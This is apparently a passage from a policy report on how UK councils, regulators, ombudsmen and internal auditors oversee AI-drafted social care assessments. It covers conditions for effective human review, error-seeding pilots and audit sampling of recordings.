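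Other researchers accept that oversight often fails and try to specify what would make it work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions: the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and divides it into layers. In a council, a social worker would correct the draft about the bath, someone else would look for the same error across hundreds of drafts and get the tool changed, and a compliance officer would check that the council complied with the law and its contract, so nobody would expect the social worker to make up for a bad tool on her own.

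This addresses Green's complaint about blame better than his complaint about evidence, because a council could set up all three layers and still not know whether they catch errors. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, likewise warns that adding a human does not ensure better outcomes and should not deflect accountability. Green's demand for evidence before adoption is reasonable, but a council can produce some of that evidence only by trying a tool. A small pilot with planted errors and an audit would let the council gather it before the tool affects thousands of people.

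### What regulators, ombudsmen and auditors check

| Body | What usually prompts it to look | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commission | A complaint, a reported data breach or its own audit | Whether the council uses personal data lawfully |
| Care Quality Commission | Its programme of council assessments | How the council carries out its adult care duties |
| Ofsted | Its inspection programme | Children's services and, jointly, special needs provision |
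| Social Work England | A concern about a named social worker | Whether that person is fit to practise |
| Ombudsmen | A complaint that the council has already had a chance to answer | Whether the council was at fault and caused an injustice |
| Council's internal auditors | The council's audit plan | Whether the council's own controls work |

The Information Commission has the most direct interest in human review. Its predecessor, the ICO, reported in its draft impact assessment of March 2026 that organisations implemented meaningful human involvement inconsistently and that oversight varied widely. In a survey, only 2 per cent of organisations that had adopted AI reported no oversight at all, but they were describing their own practice. The survey gives no separate figure for councils and does not measure how many errors anyone caught.

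The regulator learns more when it examines the tools themselves. Its audits of AI recruitment products found gaps in testing for accuracy and bias, and found that some products guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. In its AI strategy, it commits to seeking assurance from central government departments that they use automated decisions fairly and with proper oversight. A similar exercise for councils would be useful, because the regulator examined their benefits and housing systems in 2023, before most of them used AI in social care.

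People who complain to the regulator may not get an investigation. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (June 2026) reported that the ICO faced a threat of legal action over claims that it had ignored thousands of data protection complaints. Critics called its new way of sorting them a "digital bin". A regulator with limited staff has to choose its cases, but weak review in one council might first appear as a few minor complaints, which are the easiest to set aside.

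*Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (Care Quality Commission, 2026) says that the Commission does not assess or approve specific technologies. The Commission expects care providers to use AI to support human decisions, not replace them, and to monitor its output continuously. It also recognises that human oversight can add to staff workloads. It is still working out what AI means for its inspections and ratings. The document contains no findings about how well councils review AI drafts.

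Ofsted's inspectors read case files, so they can criticise thin or late records. They may find AI errors harder to spot, because a fluent assessment that wrongly says someone can get in the bath looks as good as a correct one. Social Work England could act against a social worker who signed such an assessment without reading it, but if a team misses a quarter of all errors, the problem is more with the council's system than with any one person.

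The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman covers councils in England, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own public services ombudsmen. They can examine a single case closely and recommend a remedy, but they depend on someone noticing a problem. An investigator who asks for the recording of Margaret's visit will probably find that the supplier deleted it months earlier.

Internal auditors can listen to a recording before it is deleted. The council should cover this in its data protection impact assessment and tell people that an auditor may listen. Lacey's contributors asked for practical guidance on assuring AI output, and wanted councils to monitor the accuracy of summaries as well as transcripts and to look for critical omissions. An auditor who checked ten recordings a week would spend about six hours a week listening and would check 520 in a year, not far short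 of the 600 in the example.
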